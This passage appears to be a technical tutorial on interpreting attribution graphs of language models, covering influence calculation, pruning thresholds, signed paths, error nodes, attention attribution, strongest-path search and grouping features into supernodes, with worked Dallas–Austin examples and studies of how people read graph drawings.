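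A row of B shows everything that influences one node, while a column shows everything that one node influences. The column for "Dallas" has 0.7 for Texas, 0 for "say a capital", 0.38 for "say Austin" and 0.406 for the logit. These are shares of four different totals, so their sum is meaningless.

When all the weights are positive, as they are here, influence also has a causal meaning within the graph. Removing "Dallas" would reduce the input to Texas by 70%, to "say Austin" by 38%, and to the logit by 40.6%. This assumes that every feature stays above its threshold. If Texas dropped below its threshold and switched off, the logit would lose 55% of its input.

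Ameisen and colleagues checked how well influence predicts effects between features in their research model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the activity of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between the influence in the graph and the size of the change, whether a rise or a fall, was 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the feature pairs in the same order.

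### Pruning by influence

Pruning uses the same calculation. In the appendix to *Circuit Tracing*, the algorithm first prunes nodes:

1. Convert the edge weights to shares.
2. Calculate B.
3. For each node, average its influence on the candidate outputs, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Rank the nodes by this score and keep those at the top until their running total reaches 80% of the total for all nodes.

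It then recalculates the shares and influence for the remaining nodes and prunes the edges. An edge's score is its share multiplied by the influence of its target, so a strong edge into an unimportant node ranks low. The algorithm keeps the highest-ranked edges that together make up 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and call the choice arbitrary.

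The published pseudocode multiplies B by the output probabilities along the wrong dimension, which would give every node a score of zero. The probabilities should weight the rows of B, as described in the main text. Logit nodes have no outgoing edges and always score zero, so a program also has to exempt them from pruning.

With "Austin" as the only candidate output, the Dallas graph gives this ranking:

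| Node | Influence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Say Austin | 0.700 | 27% |
| Texas | 0.480 | 46% |
| "Dallas" | 0.406 | 62% |
| Say a capital | 0.380 | 77% |
| "capital" | 0.228 | 86% |
| "state" | 0.172 | 92% |
| Three error nodes | 0.194 | 100% |

At the 80% threshold, the pseudocode keeps the first four nodes and removes "capital", "state" and the error nodes. The second stage keeps all seven edges between the remaining nodes. In the pruned graph, "say a capital" therefore has no cause, although the word "capital" supplies 60% of its input. A threshold of 90% would keep "capital" but still remove "state".

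The influence scores add up to 2.56 here, because a path of three edges counts towards all three nodes before the logit. The 80% therefore doesn't mean that the pruned graph explains 80% of the output. Late features such as "say Austin" collect influence from many paths, so they rank above the tokens that started those paths.

For long prompts, calculating the whole graph and then discarding most of it would be wasteful, because the program has to do one backward pass through the model for each node whose inputs it finds. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also describe a version that starts from the outputs, repeatedly finds the inputs of the nodes that look most influential so far, and stops after a set number of nodes. Until it explores a node, it treats that node as an error.

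### Positive and negative paths

Because influence builds on shares, it too hides whether a node raises or lowers the output. Suppose a token supplies half the input of feature X and half the input of feature Y. X supplies 0.4 of a logit's input and Y supplies −0.3:

| Path | Strength with sign | Strength without sign |
|---|---|---|
| Token → X → logit | 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.20 | 0.20 |
| Token → Y → logit | 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15 | 0.15 |
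| Total | +0.05 | 0.35 |

The token accounts for 35% of the logit's input by influence, but its net effect is only +5%. Ranking tokens by net effect would make this one look unimportant, yet suppressing X would leave only the path through Y and turn the token's effect negative. A pruning algorithm that used net effects might remove the token and both paths, while one that ignored signs would keep the token.

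To get the net effect, the reader can keep the minus signs when calculating the shares and then apply the same formula for B. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its edges, so a path with two negative edges has a positive effect. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative weights to zero instead. If the shares stayed the same, that would give 0.20 here and hide the path through Y.

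Shares can also understate an effect when a feature's inputs partly cancel. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one source and −6 from another, for a total input of 4. The first source's share is 10 out of 16, or about 63%, but without it the input would be −6 and the feature would switch off completely. The raw weights are therefore worth checking whenever a feature has large inputs of both signs.

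### Influence from error nodes

A trace has to stop when it reaches an error node. In the Dallas example, 19.4% of the logit's input comes from error nodes. The model computed that part from the prompt too, but the graph doesn't show which tokens it came from.

The error input makes the ranking of tokens less certain than it looks. If all of it came from "Dallas", that token's influence would be 0.600 instead of 0.406. If all of it came from "capital", that token's influence would be 0.422, slightly above the 0.406 for "Dallas". The ranking becomes less reliable as the error in the graph increases.

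In real graphs, error nodes can account for much more of the influence on the output than in the Dallas example. In one graph from Ameisen and colleagues, tokens account for 61% of that influence with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with per-layer transcoders, and error nodes account for the rest. Ameisen and colleagues call the tokens' share the replacement score, which would be 80.6% for the Dallas example.

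Sometimes error nodes hide all of a feature's causes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features came from. The transcoder had probably seen little text like that in training. Lindsey and colleagues, who compared results from several research groups, say there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

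A reader should therefore report the error share with any ranking of tokens. If the error share is larger than the gap between the top two tokens, the reader can't tell from the graph which one matters more.

### Effects on attention

Influence also leaves out any effect a token has by changing where the model attends, which may be how "National" contributes to the acronym "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues' intervention experiments can't confirm this because, like the graphs, they hold the attention patterns fixed. To test it, a researcher could suppress the "National" features twice, once with attention fixed and once with it free to change, and compare the results.

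*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover attention. An attention layer has several attention heads, each of which moves information between token positions in its own way. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each candidate position, and attends most to the positions that score highest.

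If the model's state at each position is a sum of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of one query feature and one key feature. With two active features at the current position and three at an earlier one, there are six such pairs, plus terms for the bias and the error. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size, which gives the reader another ranked list of direct causes, this time for why the head attended to a position. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph, so the reader knows which heads to look at.

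The second calculation was impractical with transcoders. At each layer between two features, the signal can go through one of the heads or skip them all. With ten heads per layer and five layers, that makes 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues instead broke the model's state into features after every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. This meant losing the linear edges through the MLPs, so these attributions may be harder to interpret and apply only to the prompt being studied.

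The new lists explain cases that the original graphs could not. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the text attend to names in general and especially names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, the heads attend to the option with "correct answer" features. The researchers could change the model's answer by moving these features to another option. However, error nodes still hid how the model identified 1945 as correct.

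Another example shows how a list of direct causes can mislead when it leaves out attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The "Yes" traces back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" to a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both features receive strong inputs from features on the word "banana". These inputs differ slightly, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers.

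One set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour matches, and another set does so when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The original graphs showed nearly identical causes for these opposite answers.

The method explains the score for each position but not directly why one position scored higher than the others. To find that out, the reader has to inspect the other positions' scores by hand. The labels for heads are also specific to the prompt, because a head can behave differently on other text. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have since published HeadVis, a tool for studying what a head does across many kinds of text, on Transformer Circuits Thread. Kamath and colleagues didn't return to the acronym prompt, so the explanation for "National" is still a hypothesis.

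## Finding where paths join and which route carries the effect

A token's influence on the output is one number that sums its effects along every route between them. In the Dallas example, it is 0.406 for "Dallas" and 0.228 for "capital". These totals don't show where the effects of the two words combine, which route carries most of each effect, or whether the computation could bypass a particular step.

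### The first shared descendant

A common-connection task on "Dallas" and "capital" has no answer, because the two words have no neighbour in common. "Dallas" has edges to Texas and "say Austin", while "capital" has an edge only to "say a capital". Yet both words contribute indirectly to "say Austin", "Dallas" through Texas and "capital" through "say a capital".

A circuit reader therefore needs to look for shared descendants, the nodes that both starting nodes reach when one follows the edges forwards. Here these are "say Austin" and the logit. The logit is almost always a shared descendant, so finding it isn't informative. The useful answer is the first shared descendant, meaning one that no other shared descendant feeds, directly or indirectly. In this graph it is "say Austin", which feeds the logit.

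To find it:

1. Mark every node that the first starting node reaches. These are the nodes with a nonzero entry in its column of the influence matrix B.
2. Do the same for the second starting node.
3. Keep the nodes that have both marks.
4. Cross out any that another of these nodes feeds, directly or indirectly.
5. For each node left, write down its influence from each starting node.

In the last step to "say Austin", "Dallas" contributes 0.38, "capital" contributes 0.24, and the word "state" contributes 0.16. Error nodes contribute the remaining 0.22.

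Step 4 can leave more than one node, since two features may each depend on both words without either feeding the other. With three starting nodes, different pairs can also join in different places. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each word's group of features inside the model. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group affected the "say DA_" features. Those two words therefore join at "say DA_", and "Group" joins them later, at "say DAG".

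In a dense graph, weak edges can make the procedure useless, because almost any two tokens share some early descendant. Suppose "capital" also supplied 0.02 of the input to Texas, replacing part of that feature's error share. Texas would become the first shared descendant, although "capital" would barely influence it. One remedy is to score each shared descendant by the smaller of the two tokens' influences on it. Texas would then score 0.02, "say Austin" 0.25 and the logit 0.24, so "say Austin" would again be the join.

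### How much of the effect passes through the join

Every route through a node is a route to it followed by a route from it, so the influence that passes through the node is the start's influence on the node multiplied by the node's influence on the output. The influence of "Dallas" that passes through "say Austin" is 0.38 × 0.7 = 0.266, or 66% of the word's total influence on the output. For "capital" it is 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.168, or 74%.

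About two-thirds of one word's effect and three-quarters of the other's join at "say Austin". The rest reaches the logit through direct edges from Texas and "say a capital", so it joins only there.

These amounts don't show whether the join needs both sides, which depends on the feature's threshold. In the first section's illustration, the "Austin" feature has inputs of 12, 12, 3 and 3. If its threshold is 20, losing either of the larger inputs leaves 18 and switches the feature off, so it needs both. If its threshold is 10, it stays active with only one of them. The edges are the same in both cases, so the reader has to look up the threshold or intervene in the model.

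When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, but "say a capital" was largely unaffected. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. These results are consistent with two separate paths that meet at "say Austin". The model's outputs also fit this reading. With the "Dallas" features suppressed, it named other state capitals, and with "say a capital" suppressed, it gave completions that weren't capitals.

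### Why addition needs an extra step

Some joins can't happen in one step. Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature is limited in what it can detect because its input is a sum of separate contributions. Suppose a feature takes its input directly from two numbers and is meant to detect when they add up to 5, as in 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions to these two problems are the same four that go into 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, paired differently, so the two pairs of problems have the same combined input. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the feature's threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must exceed it too, and the feature will be active for a wrong sum.

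In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, addition goes through an intermediate step, which they call lookup table features. One of these is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it feeds features for sums that end in 5. In the graph for "36+59=", the last digits of the two numbers are therefore first combined at the lookup feature, one step before the sum. Lookup features are easily confused with sum features. Ameisen and colleagues at first took a 6-and-9 feature for a feature of sums ending in 5, because they judged it by what came next in its example texts.

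Suppressing the last-digit feature on either number weakened the lookup feature and the later features for sums ending in 5 and in 95, but left the path that estimates the size of the sum mostly intact. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

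### From the shortest path to the strongest

By the definition of Lee and colleagues, the shortest route from "Dallas" to the logit is the weakest one, because they add up the weights along a path, while its strength is the product of its shares. Logarithms solve the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If each edge has the length

length = −ln(share)

then the total length of a path is −ln(strength). The minus sign turns strong edges into short ones, so a share of 1 has length 0, a share of 0.5 has length 0.69, and a share of 0.01 has length 4.61. The path with the smallest total length is then the strongest path.

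| Route from "Dallas" | Links | Lengths added | Total length | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas → say Austin → logit | 3 | 0.357 + 0.916 + 0.357 | 1.63 | 0.196 |
| Texas → logit | 2 | 0.357 + 1.609 | 1.97 | 0.14 |
| Say Austin → logit | 2 | 2.303 + 0.357 | 2.66 | 0.07 |

If each edge's length is the negative natural log of its share, the route with the largest product of shares is the shortest. No share is greater than 1, so no length is negative, and standard shortest-path algorithms such as Dijkstra's will work. Raw edge weights won't work, since a weight of 12 would have a length of −2.48. Minus signs also have to be removed before the conversion. Multiplying the original signs along the finished path then shows whether it raises or lowers the output.

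For a small graph, a reader can skip the logarithms, work forwards from the start and keep only the route with the largest product at each node. Texas gets 0.7 from "Dallas". "Say Austin" could get 0.1 directly or 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 through Texas, so the reader keeps 0.28. The logit could get 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 from Texas or 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196 from "Say Austin", so the reader keeps 0.196. The calculation for influence is similar, but it adds the routes at each node instead of keeping the largest.

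Clicking from each node to its strongest input, as readers of the viewer usually do, doesn't always find the strongest path. For example, a logit might get 0.4 of its input from feature X and 0.35 from feature Y. X has ten inputs of 0.1 each, while Y gets 0.9 of its input from a single token. A reader who starts with X follows a path of strength 0.04 and misses the path through Y, whose strength is 0.315.

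### What the strongest path leaves out

The strongest path from "Dallas" carries 48% of the word's influence (0.196 out of 0.406). The two routes through Texas together carry 83%, so reporting both summarizes how the word acts on the output better than reporting the strongest path alone.

The ranking of single paths also depends on how finely the transcoder divides a concept. In the published Dallas graph, Texas is a group of features. If the group had four features, each with the same inputs and a quarter of the Texas node's output, the route through Texas and "say Austin" would split into four paths of 0.049, and the route from Texas straight to the logit into four of 0.035. The path that skips Texas, still at 0.07, would become the strongest single path from "Dallas", even though the computation would be the same and 83% of the influence would still go through Texas. Ranking routes between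 groups of features avoids this error, provided the groups are sensible.

### How well people find the shortest path

Software can find the strongest path in either version of the graph, but people looking at a drawing have to find it by eye. The closest evidence on how well they do this comes from experiments on finding the shortest path, meaning the one with the fewest links. In an early experiment, reported in *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?* (1997), Purchase gave 55 computer science students ten drawings of the same graph, which had 16 nodes and 28 links. For each of five layout rules, one drawing followed the rule well and another followed it badly. For each drawing, the students gave the length of the shortest path between two highlighted nodes, the smallest number of nodes whose removal would disconnect the two, and the smallest number of links whose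 removal would do the same.

The table gives the mean number of errors over the three questions and the mean total time, presumably in seconds. The first figure in each cell is for the drawing that followed the rule well.

| Layout rule | Errors | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Few crossings between links | 0.29 and 0.80 | 66 and 140 |
| Few bends in links | 0.24 and 0.53 | 67 and 81 |
| Symmetry | 0.29 and 0.31 | 56 and 68 |
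| Wide angles between links at a node | 0.36 and 0.38 | 77 and 68 |
| Nodes and links on a grid | 0.36 and 0.36 | 71 and 77 |

Crossings had the largest effect. Students took more than twice as long and made almost three times as many errors when a drawing had many crossings. Bends significantly affected only errors, and symmetry significantly affected only time. The last two rules had no significant effect on either. Even in the drawing without crossings, about one answer in ten was wrong. Purchase combined the results for the three questions, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the shortest path question and how much from the removal questions.

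*Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read* refined the result about crossings with two later studies. In the first, 22 people judged the length of a path that other links crossed at various angles, and they did better when the angles were larger. In the second, 37 people looked for shortest paths in drawings of real-world graphs, and small crossing angles again made the task harder. The best predictor was the smallest crossing angle anywhere on the path. These results don't contradict Purchase, whose angle rule was about links that meet at a node.

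The shape of the path also matters. Ware, Purchase and colleagues (2002), in *Cognitive measurements of graph aesthetics*, argued that earlier work had neglected continuity, which means keeping a path of several links as straight as possible. They measured how much various properties of a drawing hindered people looking for shortest paths. Path length mattered most, and continuity was also important.

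Finding a path is much easier than finding the best one. Pohl, Schmitt and Diehl (2009), in *Comparing the Readability of Graph Layouts using Eyetracking and Task-oriented Analysis*, asked 36 students to name the nodes on a path, not necessarily the shortest, between two given nodes in random graphs of 10, 15 and 20 nodes. The drawings used hierarchical, orthogonal and force-directed layouts, the last of which places nodes as if springs held linked nodes together.

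| Layout | Correct answers | Path found was the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Force-directed | 93% | 68% |
| Orthogonal | 91% | 2% |
| Hierarchical | 58% | 40% |

With the orthogonal layout, participants almost always found a path, but it was almost never the shortest. Pohl and colleagues also recorded eye movements, which suggest that participants missed the shortest path because they ignored long links. In the hierarchical layout, participants often looked at crossings, a sign that following the links took more effort. A circuit reader who stops at the first plausible route also risks missing a shorter one. In the attribution-graph viewer, an edge that skips several layers is a long line, so readers may overlook these shortcuts too, although nobody has tested this.

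The poor result for hierarchical drawings seems to conflict with the 2014 experiment on directed graphs, in which they were among the best for paths. The results probably differ because Pohl and colleagues used random graphs. They expected the hierarchical layout to do better when people follow flows through a graph with a clear hierarchy, and an attribution graph is closer to that case.

*Stress in Graph Drawings*, a more recent paper by Mooney, Miller and colleagues, reports an experiment on how closely distances on the page match distances in the graph. A drawing has low stress if nodes that are many links apart are also far apart on the page. People were more accurate at a shortest-path task when stress was lower, in tests on random graphs drawn at nine levels of stress. But crossings may still matter more. Mooney and colleagues cite an experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues in which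 crossings influenced difficulty more than a path's deviation from the straight line between its ends did.

The viewer can't reduce stress much, because a node's token and layer fix its place in the main pane. A reader could rearrange the smaller graph in the workspace so that distances follow −ln(share), which would make strong routes look short. None of these experiments asked people to find the strongest path instead of the one with the fewest links. Finding the strongest path by eye would mean reading and multiplying the weights as well as following the lines, so it is safer to calculate it with software.

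### Whether a step can be bypassed

Purchase's questions about removing nodes are close to the circuit reader's third question. If removing one node is enough to disconnect "Dallas" from the logit, every route between them passes through that node. In the full Dallas graph, disconnecting them requires removing two nodes, because removing only Texas or only "say Austin" leaves a route through the other.

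Circuit readers want to know only whether all the directed routes between two particular nodes pass through a step, and if not, how much of the effect bypasses it. This is a narrower question than whether Texas is an articulation point, a node whose removal disconnects any part of the graph, however unimportant. If error nodes count, Texas is an articulation point even in the full graph, because its own error node feeds nothing else.

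To measure the bypass:

1. Start with the unpruned graph and find the influence of the start on the output. For "Dallas" this is 0.406.
2. Find the influence that passes through the step. For Texas it is 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.336.
3. Subtract. What remains is 0.07, the strength of the shortcut.
4. Divide by the total from step 1. The bypass carries 17% of the influence of "Dallas".

Rescaling the remaining shares to add up to 1 after deleting the node makes them too large, as it does after pruning. Without Texas, rescaling would raise the direct share of "Dallas" in "say Austin" from 0.1 to 0.167 and the share of "say Austin" in the logit from 0.7 to 0.875. The bypass would then appear to be 0.146, or 36% of the original influence.

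### How pruning creates false claims of necessity

If a reader drops every edge with a share of 0.1 or less, the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" disappears, and every remaining path from "Dallas" to the answer goes through Texas. The reader might conclude that the model must work out the state before it can name the capital, although the full graph has a route that bypasses Texas.

The influence-based algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues can produce the same false result after a small change of threshold. Their default threshold of 98% keeps the shortcut because the other six edges between the remaining nodes make up only 96.5% of the total edge score. A threshold of 95% would remove the shortcut and keep the other six.

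| Version of the graph | Routes from "Dallas" | Nodes needed to separate it from the logit | Influence that avoids Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 3 | 2 | 17% |
| Default pruning (80% of nodes, 98% of edges) | 3 | 2 | 13% |
| Same nodes, 95% of edges | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Only shares above 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

The 13% in the second row comes from rescaling the shares after pruning. In larger graphs, the missing bypass may consist of many weak routes. If twenty features each carried 2% of a token's effect around a step, a pruning threshold could remove all twenty and hide 40% of the effect.

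Pruning removes routes and never adds any, so any way around a step in a pruned graph also exists in the full graph. If the pruned graph shows no way around the step, the full graph needs checking, because pruning may have removed one. A claim that a model "must" go through a step therefore needs more support than a claim that it has an alternative.

The full graph isn't conclusive either. Removing Texas would take away 40% of the input to "say Austin", and if that feature then fell below its threshold, the shortcut would stop working too. The error nodes add more uncertainty, because the shortcut could carry anywhere from 15% to 39% of the influence of "Dallas", depending on how much of their input came from that word.

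### Parallel paths in the Michael Jordan example

Two routes can also run side by side from different words. Ameisen and colleagues describe this in their 18-layer research model, which completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and leads through features for sport and for saying the name of a sport, which raise the logits for basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and leads through basketball features, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". Some groups of features on both paths also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit that skip the path's middle steps.

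To test this reading, the researchers suppressed the "sport" group and the "Michael Jordan" group separately. Each suppression had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small effect on the other group. Both tests are necessary to show that the paths are parallel, because if the groups formed a chain, only suppressing the earlier one would affect the other. Suppressing a group for discussions of basketball, which lies in the middle of the second path, also had a large effect on the logit.

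Parallel paths can contribute differently to the output, so weakening one can have a different effect from weakening another. Here, the first path favours sports in general and the second favours basketball over football. A reader who only checked for alternative routes might wrongly dismiss the "sport" features as unimportant, because the Michael Jordan path bypasses them. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point about testing circuits. They consider necessity a restrictive standard, because a mechanism that the output doesn't strictly need can still matter when several work together.

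## Grouping features into single steps

In the published diagram of the Michael Jordan circuit, the "Michael Jordan" box is a supernode, made of many features that Ameisen and colleagues merged by hand. Some respond to the name "Michael", one in layer 1 responds to the full name, and others respond to other celebrities. One is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Other readers might have grouped the features differently, which would have changed the paths in the diagram.

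### Clusters, groups and similar links

In Lee and colleagues' taxonomy, nodes in a cluster are densely linked and nodes in a group share an attribute. Nodes can also belong together because they have similar links to other nodes. For example, two small airports might both have flights only to Athens and Rome. They aren't a cluster, because no flight connects them, and they may have nothing else in common.

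Supernodes mix all three. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts or promote similar tokens, and sometimes features with similar incoming or outgoing edges. They also generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other. Their example is the acronym prompt, where three features are active on the word "Digital":

| Criterion | What the reader compares | The three "Digital" features |
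|---|---|---|
| Shared attribute (group) | Texts that activate the features, tokens they promote | All respond to "digital", in different cases and contexts |
| Links among members (cluster) | Edges between the features | Not mentioned |
| Similar links to other nodes | The features' rows and columns in the adjacency matrix | All have positive edges to the same later nodes |

For this prompt, it matters only that the word begins with D, so grouping the three features into one step loses nothing important. In a prompt about digital cameras, the differences between their contexts might matter, and a reader might keep the features separate.

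The cluster criterion is the least reliable of the three. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so two features in the same layer are never linked, however similar they are. Densely linked nodes may also be separate steps. The simplified Dallas graph links Texas, "say Austin" and the logit to one another, but they are successive steps. Software that merged densely linked nodes could put all three in one box.

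### Seeing groups in a drawing

Most research on how people see groups concerns densely linked nodes. Bae and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dwyer and colleagues asked people to find cliques, or fully linked sets of nodes. People were slower and less accurate with an orthogonal layout than with a force-directed one, although the orthogonal layout had fewer edge crossings. Bae and colleagues suggest that force-directed layouts produce shapes that people have learned to recognise. Choosing a layout by its number of crossings alone is therefore risky, because crossings matter a great deal for following a path but may matter less for seeing a group.

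The result carries over to attribution graphs only in part. A force-directed layout would probably also put features with the same neighbours close together, because the same links pull on each of them. But the main pane of the viewer fixes each node's place by its token and layer, so closeness there is weak evidence about links. An adjacency matrix could help more, because sorting its rows by similarity puts features with similar inputs next to each other, with filled cells in the same columns. Okoe and colleagues found a small advantage for ordered matrices, but this is only indirect evidence because their participants were looking for clusters, not nodes with similar links.

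Finding connected components, another of the 2006 connectivity tasks, is seldom useful here, because a pruned graph normally forms one component.

### How to form a supernode

The published examples suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down the claim that the diagram should support, such as "the model works out the state before the capital".
2. Collect the features that might play the same part in it, with their token positions.
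3. Read the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes, and note what the features share that matters for the claim.
4. Compare their incoming and outgoing edges, including the signs.
5. Separate any features that push the same later node in opposite directions.
6. Name the supernode after what the members share, and leave out features that don't fit.

The fifth step matters because opposite effects cancel when added. If one feature contributes +4 to a logit and another contributes −3, the merged box has an edge of +1 and looks almost irrelevant, though suppressing either feature alone would change the logit considerably.

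How finely to group features depends on the prompt. Patel and colleagues suggest that for the Dallas prompt, features for the surrounding southern states might form one supernode while the Texas features form their own. They also keep features for a concept apart from features that promote the word for it, because merging the two would hide a step. A feature for Texas is active on text about Texas, whereas a "say Texas" feature is active just before the word appears.

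Readers also have to decide which features to leave out. Ameisen and colleagues often omit parts of a circuit that are necessary but dull, such as features that detect that the prompt is a maths problem. Partly for this reason, they don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the finished diagrams explain. They leave readers to judge whether the groupings are sensible.

The size of a supernode also affects experiments on it. In the acronym circuit, "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. Reversing the sign of the "say _A" feature's activity had only a minor effect on the output, and a clear effect required multiplying it by −5. This is partly because "say _A" has only one feature, so a weak response to an intervention doesn't necessarily mean that the step is unimportant.

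### A path that merging creates

The most serious mistake in grouping is to draw a path that the model doesn't have. Suppose two features, t1 and t2, both respond to mentions of Texas. The word "Dallas" feeds t1, which has no edge to "say Austin". The feature t2 feeds "say Austin" but gets its input from the word "state" and an error node. Neither feature connects "Dallas" to "say Austin". If a reader merges the two as "Texas", the diagram shows a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", as if the model went from the city to the state to the capital.

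The merged path even gets a strength. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from supernode S to supernode T as a weighted average over the members of T:

```
                sum over members n of T:  e(n) × (share of n's input from S)
edge(S → T)  =  ------------------------------------------------------------
                           sum over members n of T:  e(n)
```

Here e(n) is the fraction of n's input that comes from outside T, so a member that gets most of its input from other members counts for less. If t1 and t2 have no edge between them, e(n) is 1 for both, and the edge into "Texas" is a plain average. The edge out of "Texas" is the sum of what the two members supply. With fictitious shares, this gives:

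| Node | Share of its input from "Dallas" | Share it supplies to "say Austin" | Strength of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| t2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Merged "Texas" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The diagram shows 16% of the input to "say Austin" coming through a path that carries nothing. The courier company's route through Europe in Saket and colleagues' example has the same fault.

Merging can also make a real path look weaker than it is. If t1 received 0.8 from "Dallas" and also supplied the 0.4 to "say Austin", the true strength would be 0.32, but the merged diagram would still show 0.16. The merged strength is exactly right if the members have no edges among themselves and all get the same share of their input from the source. The "Digital" features probably come close to this, since they all respond to the same word.

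An edge between the grouped features changes the result. Suppose t1 supplies half of t2's input. The path from "Dallas" through t1 and t2 to "say Austin" then exists, with a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. The formula gives t2 half the weight of t1, so the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" is 0.8 ÷ 1.5 = 0.53, and the merged path has a strength of 0.21. The diagram shows a real path but overstates its strength.

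To check a path through a supernode:

1. List its members, with the share that each receives from the step before and the share that each supplies to the step after.
2. Multiply the two numbers for each member and add up the products.
3. Add any paths that run from one member to another inside the supernode.
4. Compare the total with the strength of the path in the merged diagram. If they differ a lot, split the supernode.

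It is safer still to calculate influence on the unmerged graph and use the supernodes only for drawing.

Interventions on whole supernodes can miss the error. Suppressing "Dallas" would weaken t1 and so reduce the total activity of the "Texas" supernode. Suppressing the whole "Texas" supernode would weaken t2 and therefore "say Austin". Both results are consistent with the false path. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppress whole supernodes and report the total activity of the others, so their tests can have this weakness. Suppressing t1 alone would reveal the error, because "say Austin" wouldn't change.

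Merging can create loops too. The Copenhagen and Denmark features in the per-layer graph reinforce each other, so if a reader merged each set into one box, arrows would run both ways between the two boxes, even though the underlying graph is acyclic. The reader could then no longer calculate influence by hand, because that requires working backwards from the latest node. Splitting each box by layer would remove the loop.

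### Grouping by similar edges

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically in two ways: by their decoder vectors, which describe what each feature adds to the model's internal state, and by the graph's adjacency matrix. They found no automated method that covered the range of groupings they needed to illustrate their claims. This is understandable, since what the features in a group must share depends on the claim, but a fixed measure of similarity applies the same standard to every claim. They give no figures, so we can't tell how far the automatic groupings were from their own.

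*ADAG* compares the roles of features more directly. It gives each feature a profile that records how much each prompt token contributes to the feature and how much the feature contributes to each candidate output. Two features count as similar only if both parts of their profiles match. In the example above, t1 depends on "Dallas" and t2 on "state", so the token parts don't overlap and the similarity is zero. The software is therefore less likely to merge them, but a person still chooses the number of clusters, and if it is too low, unlike features may be grouped together.

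The paper tests whether clusters contain similar features, whether a few huge clusters dominate, and whether features with opposite effects on the output end up together. On prompts about state capitals, with 16 clusters, only 0.1% of the pairs within clusters had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method, applied to the same profiles. But the clusters weren't clearly separate. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter, better-separated clusters, was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. The experiment used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it doesn't show how well the method would group transcoder features.

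### Probe prompting and the two graph scores

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, cites an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast that one prompt takes an experienced person about two hours. Patel and colleagues' figure of one to two hours is similar, but neither paper timed anyone. Birardi's method takes 10 to 20 minutes. A language model suggests relevant concepts and writes short prompts that keep the sentence pattern but change the content, for instance from Texas to California. The software measures how each feature responds to these probes and sorts the features by fixed rules:

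- A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes becomes a detector for that word.
- A feature in layer 7 or later that mostly peaks on words such as "is" or "the" becomes a "say X" feature, and its name comes from a nearby content word.
- A feature whose activity spreads over a whole phrase becomes a relationship feature.

Birardi judges the resulting graphs by two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. The replacement score is the tokens' share of the influence on the output. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct inputs that comes from tokens and features, averaged with more weight on nodes that have more influence. Features that a reader leaves out count as errors.

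The simplified Dallas graph, whose replacement score is 0.81, shows how the scores differ. The logit, "say Austin", Texas and "say a capital" have weights of 1, 0.7, 0.48 and 0.38, which add up to 2.56. The error nodes' influence is 0.194, so the completeness score is 1 − 0.194 ÷ 2.56 = 0.92. If a reader leaves out "say a capital", both scores fall:

| Version of the Dallas graph | Replacement | Completeness |
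|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Without "say a capital" | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Replacement falls further than completeness because a path counts towards replacement only if the reader can follow it all the way back to a token. Completeness still counts the part of each node's input that the reader can explain.

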